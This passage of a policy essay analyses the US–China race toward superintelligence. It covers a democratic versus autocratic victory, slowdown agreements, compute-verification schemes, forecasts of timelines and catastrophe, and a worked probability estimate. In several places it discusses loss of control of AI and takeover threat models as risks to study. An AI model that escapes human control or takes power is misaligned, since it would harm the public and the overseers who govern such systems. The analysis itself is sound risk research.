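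If there were several powers, they would also remain under pressure to race. Rendall and colleagues warn that states that do not put power first may lose influence to those that do, which could end in catastrophe even if every AI obeyed its owner. Each state might automate its army sooner than it wanted because it feared the others, making a coup at home easier. Near-equality between powers protects best against permanent rule by one group, but it does less to prevent war or haste.

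### The argument for a democratic victory

Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win partly because he feared superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues consider that fear reasonable, but they share Katzke and Futerman's worry that an American victory could end democracy at home. Both fears could be justified. An elected government that answers to courts, a legislature and a free press is much less likely to abuse such power, provided those institutions still work once it has the AI.

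Suppose that lasting tyranny is 80% likely if an autocracy wins and 20% likely if a democracy wins, and that each has an even chance of winning. The overall risk of tyranny is then 50%. If racing raises the democracy's chance of winning to 70% and changes nothing else, the risk falls to 38%. But if the secrecy and centralisation of a race also raise the risk of tyranny under the democracy from 20% to 37%, the overall risk returns to about 50%. Racing to help the democracy win can therefore fail to reduce the risk, even when it matters a great deal which country wins.

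A democratic victory would also look different to people in other countries. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and nobody else votes in their elections. If the United States became dominant, its constitution would protect its own citizens from the government far more than it would protect everyone else. Other countries might reasonably prefer American dominance to a dictatorship's and still want the power to refuse American demands.

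The case for racing is therefore strongest for a democracy that has already limited what its own leaders can do with AI. In September 2026 Trump said that the country needed only a smart president to rein in the technology, according to a *New York Times* report that Rendall and colleagues cite.

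## Whether the race can be slowed by agreement

Companies and governments that fear both losing the race and winning it badly could agree to slow down together. If nobody could change the race's course, it might still be momentous, but no decision within it would be pivotal. If one side held back, another would build superintelligence instead, just as a hunter who spared one of the last glyptodonts would only have left it for another hunter to kill.

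Even a small chance of agreement would lower the expected risk. Roussel and colleagues attributed a 15% risk of disaster to racing. If serious negotiations had a 5% chance of removing that risk, attempting them would reduce it by 0.75 percentage points. If the disaster were extinction, that would be equivalent to saving about 62 million lives, roughly the number of people who die worldwide each year.

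### Calls for a ban or a slower pace

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that people can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports doing so. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

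By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute had counted 134,015 signatures on the statement. That is fewer people than vote in a typical election for one US House seat, so the range of signatories is better evidence of political support than their number. The statement would not restrict ordinary AI, but it does not specify who would decide whether a consensus was broad enough, or where ordinary progress ends.

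Others want a slower pace instead of a ban. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and on 12 September Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of its progress, and that countries cooperate worldwide, according to ANI. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported.

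The step that companies could take alone would also slow them least. Coordinating their pace also raises a legal problem, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit supply. They would probably need a government's permission, and Trump had already refused to give up any of the American lead.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. An auditor might catch a company breaking its own rules, but a company could adopt all three measures and still train its next model as fast as it liked.

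In 2025, Alexandr Wang told Trump that America must win the AI war, but by 22 November 2026 his tone had changed. In his essay "Superintelligence is Arriving", he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI a thousand times smarter than they were in every field. He said society should not accept a "handover" to AI and that researchers would have to leave the "default path", according to VOA. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, reposted the essay and urged Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027.

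CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that her party had won both houses of Congress on 3 November. But a post by one member does not establish party policy, and Trump could veto a bill. Supporters of any American law would also have to answer the objection that China would carry on.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Neither government's account of Trump's talks in Beijing in May 2026 explicitly mentioned competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. By late September the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI, as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

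After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that China's State Council announced the same two measures in nearly the same words, but wrote "AI" instead of "super intelligence". The two governments still had to settle the details of the incident channel when the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

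The written record of the Shenzhen meeting contains much less than the spoken one. In China's published account, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the two countries also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". The Chinese account mentions no limits on military systems. Trump and Xi also issued a declaration with Vladimir Putin that day, but none of the four points listed in Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026) concerns AI.

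American officials claimed more. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding. The same day Trump said he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details or date, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

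The understanding on military decisions builds on one from November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that Bessent described something broader but did not explain how much human involvement would be enough. A commander might approve a whole operation or each separate strike. An officer who approves a machine's list of 500 targets in ten minutes has taken part in every decision but spent an average of only 1.2 seconds on each.

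Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He added that China's army wants AI partly to act faster than its enemies. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Inspectors would find this harder than counting missiles, because they can't easily tell whether an officer or a program made a decision. The agreement is most likely to hold where each army fears mistakes by its own AI.

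None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories must keep their lead. On the day he announced the guardrails, Trump also said, "Whoever wins SI wins" (quoted in Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his administration restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. The economist Cui Fan concluded that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its advantage.

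The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972. An incident channel may be a first step toward limits, but it is weak evidence that they are near.

### What an agreement would have to do

To slow the race, governments would have to define a limit, count the chips that could be used to break it, check what data centres are running, find secret projects and respond to cheating.

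Computing power is the easiest thing to limit, because it depends on physical equipment. A treaty could forbid any training run above a certain number of operations, such as California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. Some models already exceed that figure, so a limit there would stop companies from even repeating their recent work, while a higher one would allow a few more generations of models. A limit on what AI can do would address the danger more directly, but it would be as hard to define as the red line that Hendrycks proposed.

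#### Counting chips

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, though it might reach only 40% of that speed in training. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need about 32,000 of these chips for 90 days. With cooling and other equipment, they would use about 45 megawatts, as much as 37,000 average American homes. Few companies make such chips, and a new building that needs this much power is hard to hide from satellites or an electricity company.

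Small errors in the count could still be serious. If inspectors lost track of 1% of ten million chips, the missing 100,000 could complete the same run in a month. Records of new sales would not show where smugglers had taken old chips, so the count would have to start with inspections of existing data centres.

Harack and colleagues concluded in "Verification for International AI Governance" (2025) that states could verify many agreements on AI without speculative advances in technology. Registering large data centres, tracking new chips and stationing inspectors on site mostly require permission that governments have not given.

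#### Checking the work

Checking what the chips are doing is harder, because no company or army wants a rival's inspectors to see its models. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips record samples of a model's weights during training. Inspectors could then repeat short stretches of the training and see whether the results matched the developer's records. If the records for 5% of the stretches were false, checking 60 stretches at random would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one false record.

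Checking a developer's training records works only if they cover everything its chips did. A developer could keep accurate records of permitted training and leave out the rest, so inspectors would need secure chips or some other way to account for each chip's time. They would also have to repeat the recorded training without taking the model away. Engineers could develop such methods, but rival states have not yet relied on them.

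#### Finding and stopping cheats

Intelligence agencies and informants would have to find secret projects. If satellite images, electricity records and informants each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a hidden site within a year, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of them did. But a government might defeat both satellite images and electricity records by putting its chips inside an existing factory, and the chance of exposure would then be much lower.

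Other countries also have to discover a violation early enough to act. A country that expelled inspectors from a data centre with 300,000 H100s could complete the run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about ten days. An agreement could provide more warning by spreading chips among several countries or requiring owners to dismantle the largest clusters. Either would be a much bigger sacrifice than letting inspectors in.

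The Baruch Plan ran into trouble partly over who could veto punishment. The United States and its allies could punish a Chinese breach of a treaty by cutting off chips and chipmaking equipment. On 15 November Washington and nine partners, including Japan and South Korea, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. China is not among the partners and has fewer ways to punish an American breach, so it might see a treaty as rules that only the other side could enforce.

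### Whether better algorithms would defeat a limit

A limit on computing power restrains AI only while powerful AI needs a lot of it. The table applies three of the rates of improvement that Cunningham and colleagues cite to a model that now takes 90 days to train on 32,000 chips.

| Computing power needed each year, compared with the year before | Chips needed after three years | Chips needed after five years |
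|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 9,500 | 4,200 |
| A third | 1,200 | 130 |
| A tenth | 32 | fewer than one |

At the middle rate, a project that once needed its own power supply would fit into a few rooms after five years. Chips would improve as well, unless the treaty stopped that too. Governments could lower the limit each year, but they would eventually have to supervise universities, small companies and perhaps people's homes.

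However, these rates come from an industry that was spending heavily to improve its algorithms. A limit would remove most of the large experiments and much of the reason to pay for them. If the best ideas matter mainly in large training runs, progress under a limit could be closer to the rate for small models in the top row. A treaty could also restrict research on algorithms, though inspectors would find that research much harder to detect than a data centre. On the other hand, automated researchers might need far fewer experiments than people do, which would make progress faster.

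The objection is very strong against a permanent ban that relies only on counting chips, but weaker against a pause of a few years. Even at the middle rate, anyone cheating would still need more than a thousand chips after three years. The results of a pause would then depend on how people use the time.

### Slowing down without an agreement

The United States might be able to slow down without a treaty, because if American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have fewer new models to distill and fewer proven methods to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies closely.

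Giving up computing power would also set the leader back less than one might expect. If the computing power behind leading models grows fivefold a year, a company that gave up half its supply would lose only about five months. ChinaTalk expects such restrictions to use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it. But losing five months of a six- or seven-month lead would leave a narrow margin, so the argument depends heavily on China slowing down as well. If Chinese companies need less help than ChinaTalk thinks, the United States could lose its lead before noticing the mistake.

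ChinaTalk also considers requiring companies to test new models for longer before release. If China gains six months by following American releases, delaying them another six months might leave the gap about the same. Testers would have more time, but the race would not slow, because companies would keep building better models in private. The delay would also hide their progress from rivals, which could make a safe pace harder to sustain, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

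### Choosing under uncertainty

A RAND paper of September 2026 compares seven possible American strategies, from domination to a global halt. In the most desperate one, the United States would build remote settlements to help some people survive hostile AI. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises the five uncertainties on which the choice depends:

- How close AI is to being too dangerous to build.
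- Whether people and advanced AI can coexist stably.
- Whether countries can cooperate to restrain development.
- Whether one country can gain a decisive advantage.
- Whether anyone can suppress a rival's AI programme.

Because nobody knows the answers, RAND recommends a strategy called "Freedom of Action". The United States would pay now for safety research, emergency plans, better monitoring of computing power and tools to verify agreements, so that it could choose later. William MacAskill's 2026 proposal would also leave much to a later global convention on governing an intelligence explosion. The table lists these two with four other options.

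| Strategy | What it assumes | Main objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing to win | Rivals will not hold back, and the winner can control its AI | Racing provokes rivals and leaves less time for safety | If they would race anyway, holding back favours whoever is least careful |
| Freedom of Action | There is time to prepare before choosing | Development continues, so some choices may disappear | Monitoring and emergency plans help whatever the choice |
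| Moratorium | The danger is close, and states can detect cheating in time | A secret project could overtake everyone who had stopped | Large projects are hard to hide, and small ones would need much better algorithms |
| Global convention | Governments can agree before events overtake them | A country that is far ahead has little reason to share power | Countries could agree on the rules before they know who will lead |
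| Joint project | Rivals can share control of one system | It concentrates power, and a partner could leave with the technology | Its members would no longer race one another and could check one another's power |
| Shared safety research | Some safety methods help everyone without making AI much more capable | Methods that make AI obey also make it more useful to armies | Countries can share tests and incident reports without sharing models |

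These strategies can overlap. A government could keep its options open while sharing safety research, and a convention could produce a moratorium or a joint project. Racing is harder to combine with the others, because secrecy and suspicion make inspections less acceptable.

Some options become harder to use with time, although keeping options open is attractive under so much uncertainty. If the computing power needed falls to a third every year, a government that waits three years before seeking a moratorium will have to look for groups of 1,200 chips instead of 32,000. More countries may have such chips by then, and more companies will have money at stake. Tools for verifying an agreement lose value with delay, so they should come early in any programme like RAND's.

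Clark, who helped found the AI developer Anthropic, thinks current American policy is closest to pure acceleration, like spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. That description is a little too simple, given the export controls and the talks with China, but neither would do much to stop an American company.

Supporters of a race and supporters of a moratorium disagree largely about whether rivals can restrain themselves, and governments could test that at little risk. The United States and China could each let the other's inspectors count the chips in one civilian data centre, where a failed trial would reveal few secrets. An even less risky test would be to see whether either government uses the incident channel to report an embarrassing failure of its own.

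## How to combine the steps into a probability

Until governments run such tests, anyone judging the claim has to estimate the probability that a race would define history. The estimate can start from a prior, the probability one would give the claim before looking at any evidence about AI.

### How special is this century?

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during "the hinge of history", a period that will decide whether humanity has a long future. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues that this is quite unlikely. He traces the belief to two views. One is that people have gained the power to destroy themselves before learning to use it wisely. The other is that some technology, most likely superhuman AI, will let whoever controls it entrench their values indefinitely.

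Part of his argument is about how many periods there are. If civilisation lasts a million years, it has 10,000 centuries, and only one can be the most influential, so the prior for this century is 1 in 10,000. (The figure is only an illustration. MacAskill gives none, as a reader's notes, *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, point out.)

The prior odds are then 1 to 9,999. If the evidence is 100 times as likely in the most influential century as in any other, the odds rise to 100 to 9,999, a probability of about 1%. To reach even odds, the evidence must favour the claim by about 10,000 to 1. By comparison, 13 heads in a row favour the theory that a coin has two heads over the theory that it is fair by about 8,000 to 1.

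MacAskill also argues from past experience that people's knowledge and opportunities tend to grow, so later generations may have more influence than ours. He accepts that some evidence, such as remarkably fast economic growth, favors the present, but thinks it too weak to outweigh these two arguments, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*.

Toby Ord replied that early periods deserve a higher prior. Extinction or permanent lock-in can happen only once, so a later century can be decisive only if no earlier one was. Suppose each century from now on has a 1% chance of settling the future if no earlier century has. This century's chance is then 1%, but the chance that the future is settled 500 centuries from now is below 0.01%, because it would probably have been settled before then.

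The 1% is a guess, and people have lived through about 3,000 centuries without such an event. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for events that have never happened would put the chance for the next century at about 1 in 3,000. That is still low, but it doesn't depend on how long civilisation will last, whereas MacAskill's method would reduce the prior to 1 in ten million if the future lasted a billion years.

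Counting centuries may also be the wrong way to set the prior. *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, an essay loosely based on Ord's argument, accepts this method for asteroid strikes. Someone who lives for 100 of humanity's 300,000 years has a 0.03% chance of being alive for the biggest one. But people invent new weapons, and about 7% of everyone ever born is alive today. If decisive events arise in proportion to the number of people, the prior for one occurring in our lifetimes is about 7%, and evidence favoring that by 13 to 1 is enough for even odds.

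MacAskill's definition of influence also doesn't match the question about a race. He defines it as how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources now, because he wants to know whether altruists should spend their money or invest it. On this definition, a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole future, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one. A race could likewise define history even if nobody in it knew how to improve the result. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) finds further ambiguities in the definition and criticises both of MacAskill's arguments.

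Many events can define history by passing the tests of significance, persistence and contingency, but only one can be the most influential ever. If one century in 20 contained a history-defining event, the prior would be 5%, and evidence of 19 to 1 would raise it to 50%. MacAskill's argument is a good reason to distrust claims that the AI race is the most important event of all time, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the claim that it could define history.

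### When superintelligence might arrive

Forecasts of advanced AI range from next year to the next century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. Metaculus is a website where volunteers make forecasts, and AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published its latest forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026).

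| Forecasters and date | What has to arrive | Condition | Middle or most likely date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | 2047 |
| The same researchers | Machines that could take over every occupation | The same | 2116 |
| About 1,900 Metaculus users, July 2026 | One system that passes a long conversation test, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | Its developer announces it publicly | October 2032 |
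| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists | 2050 |
| Six AI Futures forecasters, November 2026 | AI researchers so good that a company would rather have them alone than the best human team without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |

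The wording of a forecasting question can by itself move the predicted date by decades. Researchers in the 2023 survey put the second milestone, which concerns occupations, 69 years after the first, which concerns tasks, even though occupations are made up of tasks. On Metaculus, the date for "weakly general" AI, which has to pass easier tests, was August 2028, four years before the date in the table.

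The conditions matter too. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The 2050 date applies only if that happens, as does a 25% chance of AGI by 2039. Without the condition, the chances are roughly 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039. (Superforecasters gave 2047 instead of 2050.)

The panel may be too cautious. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure for Claude Mythos Preview that was already 3.1 hours. That is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but success on software tasks is weak evidence about every office job.

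AI Futures has changed its dates often. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had superintelligence arriving in late 2027. By the end of 2025 the group had moved the date to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for automated programming forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. Yet in November all six forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

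Their main reason was a METR report of 5 November. Four of METR's researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its AI was improving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. In the AI Futures model, the chance of such an acceleration by then had been less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues reached similar dates by several methods, but most of the methods rely on the same report or on other data about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

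Other people close to the industry were just as alarmed. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that, within six months, a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls such a short timescale an outlier even among the people who fear AI most. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

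Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published METR report, so outsiders cannot check it. OpenAI, which published richer data about itself two weeks later, found only a small acceleration on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones. The writer Ramez Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario had predicted. He used little or no Anthropic data because the company has not released enough. The case for 2027 therefore relies mostly on evidence from Anthropic, while much of the case against it relies on evidence from other companies, so both could be right if Anthropic is pulling ahead.

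Forecasters also disagree about whether AI that is good at research would soon become good at everything else. Those who expect a strong feedback loop will put superintelligence soon after the first automated researcher, while others may put it decades later because they expect slow experiments and persistent practical problems. Asking more people would not remove the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

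### How likely people think a catastrophe is

Estimates of the chance of catastrophe vary as much as the dates. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe (the death of at least a tenth of humanity) at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) put a similar question to four leading AI models in September. The models' median forecast was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

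AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still have to learn how far that success extends to less ordinary ones. A question about a catastrophe decades away is very far from ordinary. The four models' estimates on the 2050 question ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

Other estimates are much higher. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of the researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In September 2025, Dario Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as his estimate of human extinction, though his wording was vaguer.

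For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated 24 risks late in 2025. They gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years under business as usual. Competition between developers was among the five sources of harm they expected to be most severe. But their examples of catastrophe were a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which are far smaller than the death of a tenth of humanity, about 830 million people, so their estimates of more than 10% are compatible with the 0.3% figure.

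None of these surveys measures the chance that a race will define history. Most of them include disasters that would happen without a race, and counting deaths leaves out the case where a country gains lasting dominance without killing anyone.

### A worked example

To illustrate the calculation with made-up figures, suppose there is a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2040 and, if it comes, a 70% chance that somebody builds it in a race. Suppose also that racing then has a 10% chance of causing lasting dominance, a 15% chance of causing war and a 20% chance of causing loss of control, counting only cases that would not have happened without the race.

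If the three outcomes are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8, or about 61%. The chance of at least one is therefore about 39%, and the total is

0.5 × 0.7 × 0.39 = about 14%.

The table shows the total after halving or doubling each figure. Doubling 70% would exceed 100%, so that figure is raised to 100% instead.

| Figure changed | Total if halved | Total if doubled |
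|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence by 2040 (50%) | 7% | 27% |
| Built in a race (70%) | 7% | 19% |
| Racing causes dominance (10%) | 12% | 16% |
| Racing causes war (15%) | 12% | 17% |
| Racing causes loss of control (20%) | 11% | 19% |
| All five | 2% | 66% |

The date affects the total most because every outcome in the example depends on it. Replacing the 50% with the expert panel's rough 20% for AGI by 2039 lowers the total to about 5%, even though AGI is an easier standard than superintelligence. Someone who shares the AI Futures group's views might put the chance at 95%, which raises the total to 26%.

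The example's estimate is also more pessimistic than the panel's. It implies a 7% chance that racing causes loss of control by 2040, while the experts gave only a 2% chance to any AI-caused catastrophe by 2050. The two figures don't strictly conflict, because losing control need not kill a tenth of humanity, but anyone who adopts the 20% should be able to explain why they think the experts are too optimistic.

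### Where such calculations go wrong

Sceptics can make almost any argument look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. If each of the five steps in the argument for a decisive race has a 50% chance, multiplying those chances gives about 3%. This figure is correct only if each 50% is the chance of a step given that the earlier ones have happened. People often estimate each step separately, although the same causes make several of them likely.

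In Sytsma's simulations of economic dominance, AI improved itself in 62% of runs and a hundredfold gap appeared in 51%. Multiplying these shares gives 32%, but both things happened in 49% of runs because self-improvement usually caused the gap. The four AI models' forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 also depended on progress, rising by a factor of 1.42 when they assumed faster progress over the next six months.

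In the worked example, racing would make superintelligence by 2040 more likely, so the 70% has to be the chance of a race if superintelligence arrives by then. The three outcomes may not be independent either. The total would be about 16% if no two could happen together, and 7% if war and dominance happened only when people also lost control.

Leaving out routes by which a race could define history makes the total too low. The example stops at 2040. If superintelligence had a further 30% chance of arriving later, and the other figures stayed the same, the total would rise to about 22%. States might also fight over superintelligence even if nobody ever built it. And the example includes only bad outcomes, although a race could also define history by preventing a dictatorship from dominating the world.

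Another mistake is to count outcomes that would have happened without a race, which makes the total too high. Suppose people would lose control of superintelligence 30% of the time in a race and 10% of the time without one. If racing never prevents a loss of control, only the difference of 20 percentage points belongs in the calculation. The expert panel also gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture. That forecast is about the technology, and most of that probability might remain without a race.

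Comparing futures with a race to futures without one does not fully solve this problem. Alexander uses the example of how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash. Crashes might be more common after such wins merely because a weak economy leads to both. Similarly, states may be more likely to race when AI is advancing dangerously fast. Catastrophe would then be more common in futures with a race even if racing added nothing to the danger.

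Finally, a calculation can make guesses look like measurements. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this objection in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from thousands of similar drivers, and astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids from physics and past strikes. Human extinction by AI has no comparable record or reliable theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the published probabilities as guesses that governments should not use to justify burdensome policies.

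Nobody can check the 14% against experience, and a government that quoted it as a finding would mislead the public. But a government that refuses to give a number still has to judge whether the danger is small enough to accept. If it lets the race continue, it is acting as if the danger is, and it owes the public its reasons as much as a government that restricts AI does.
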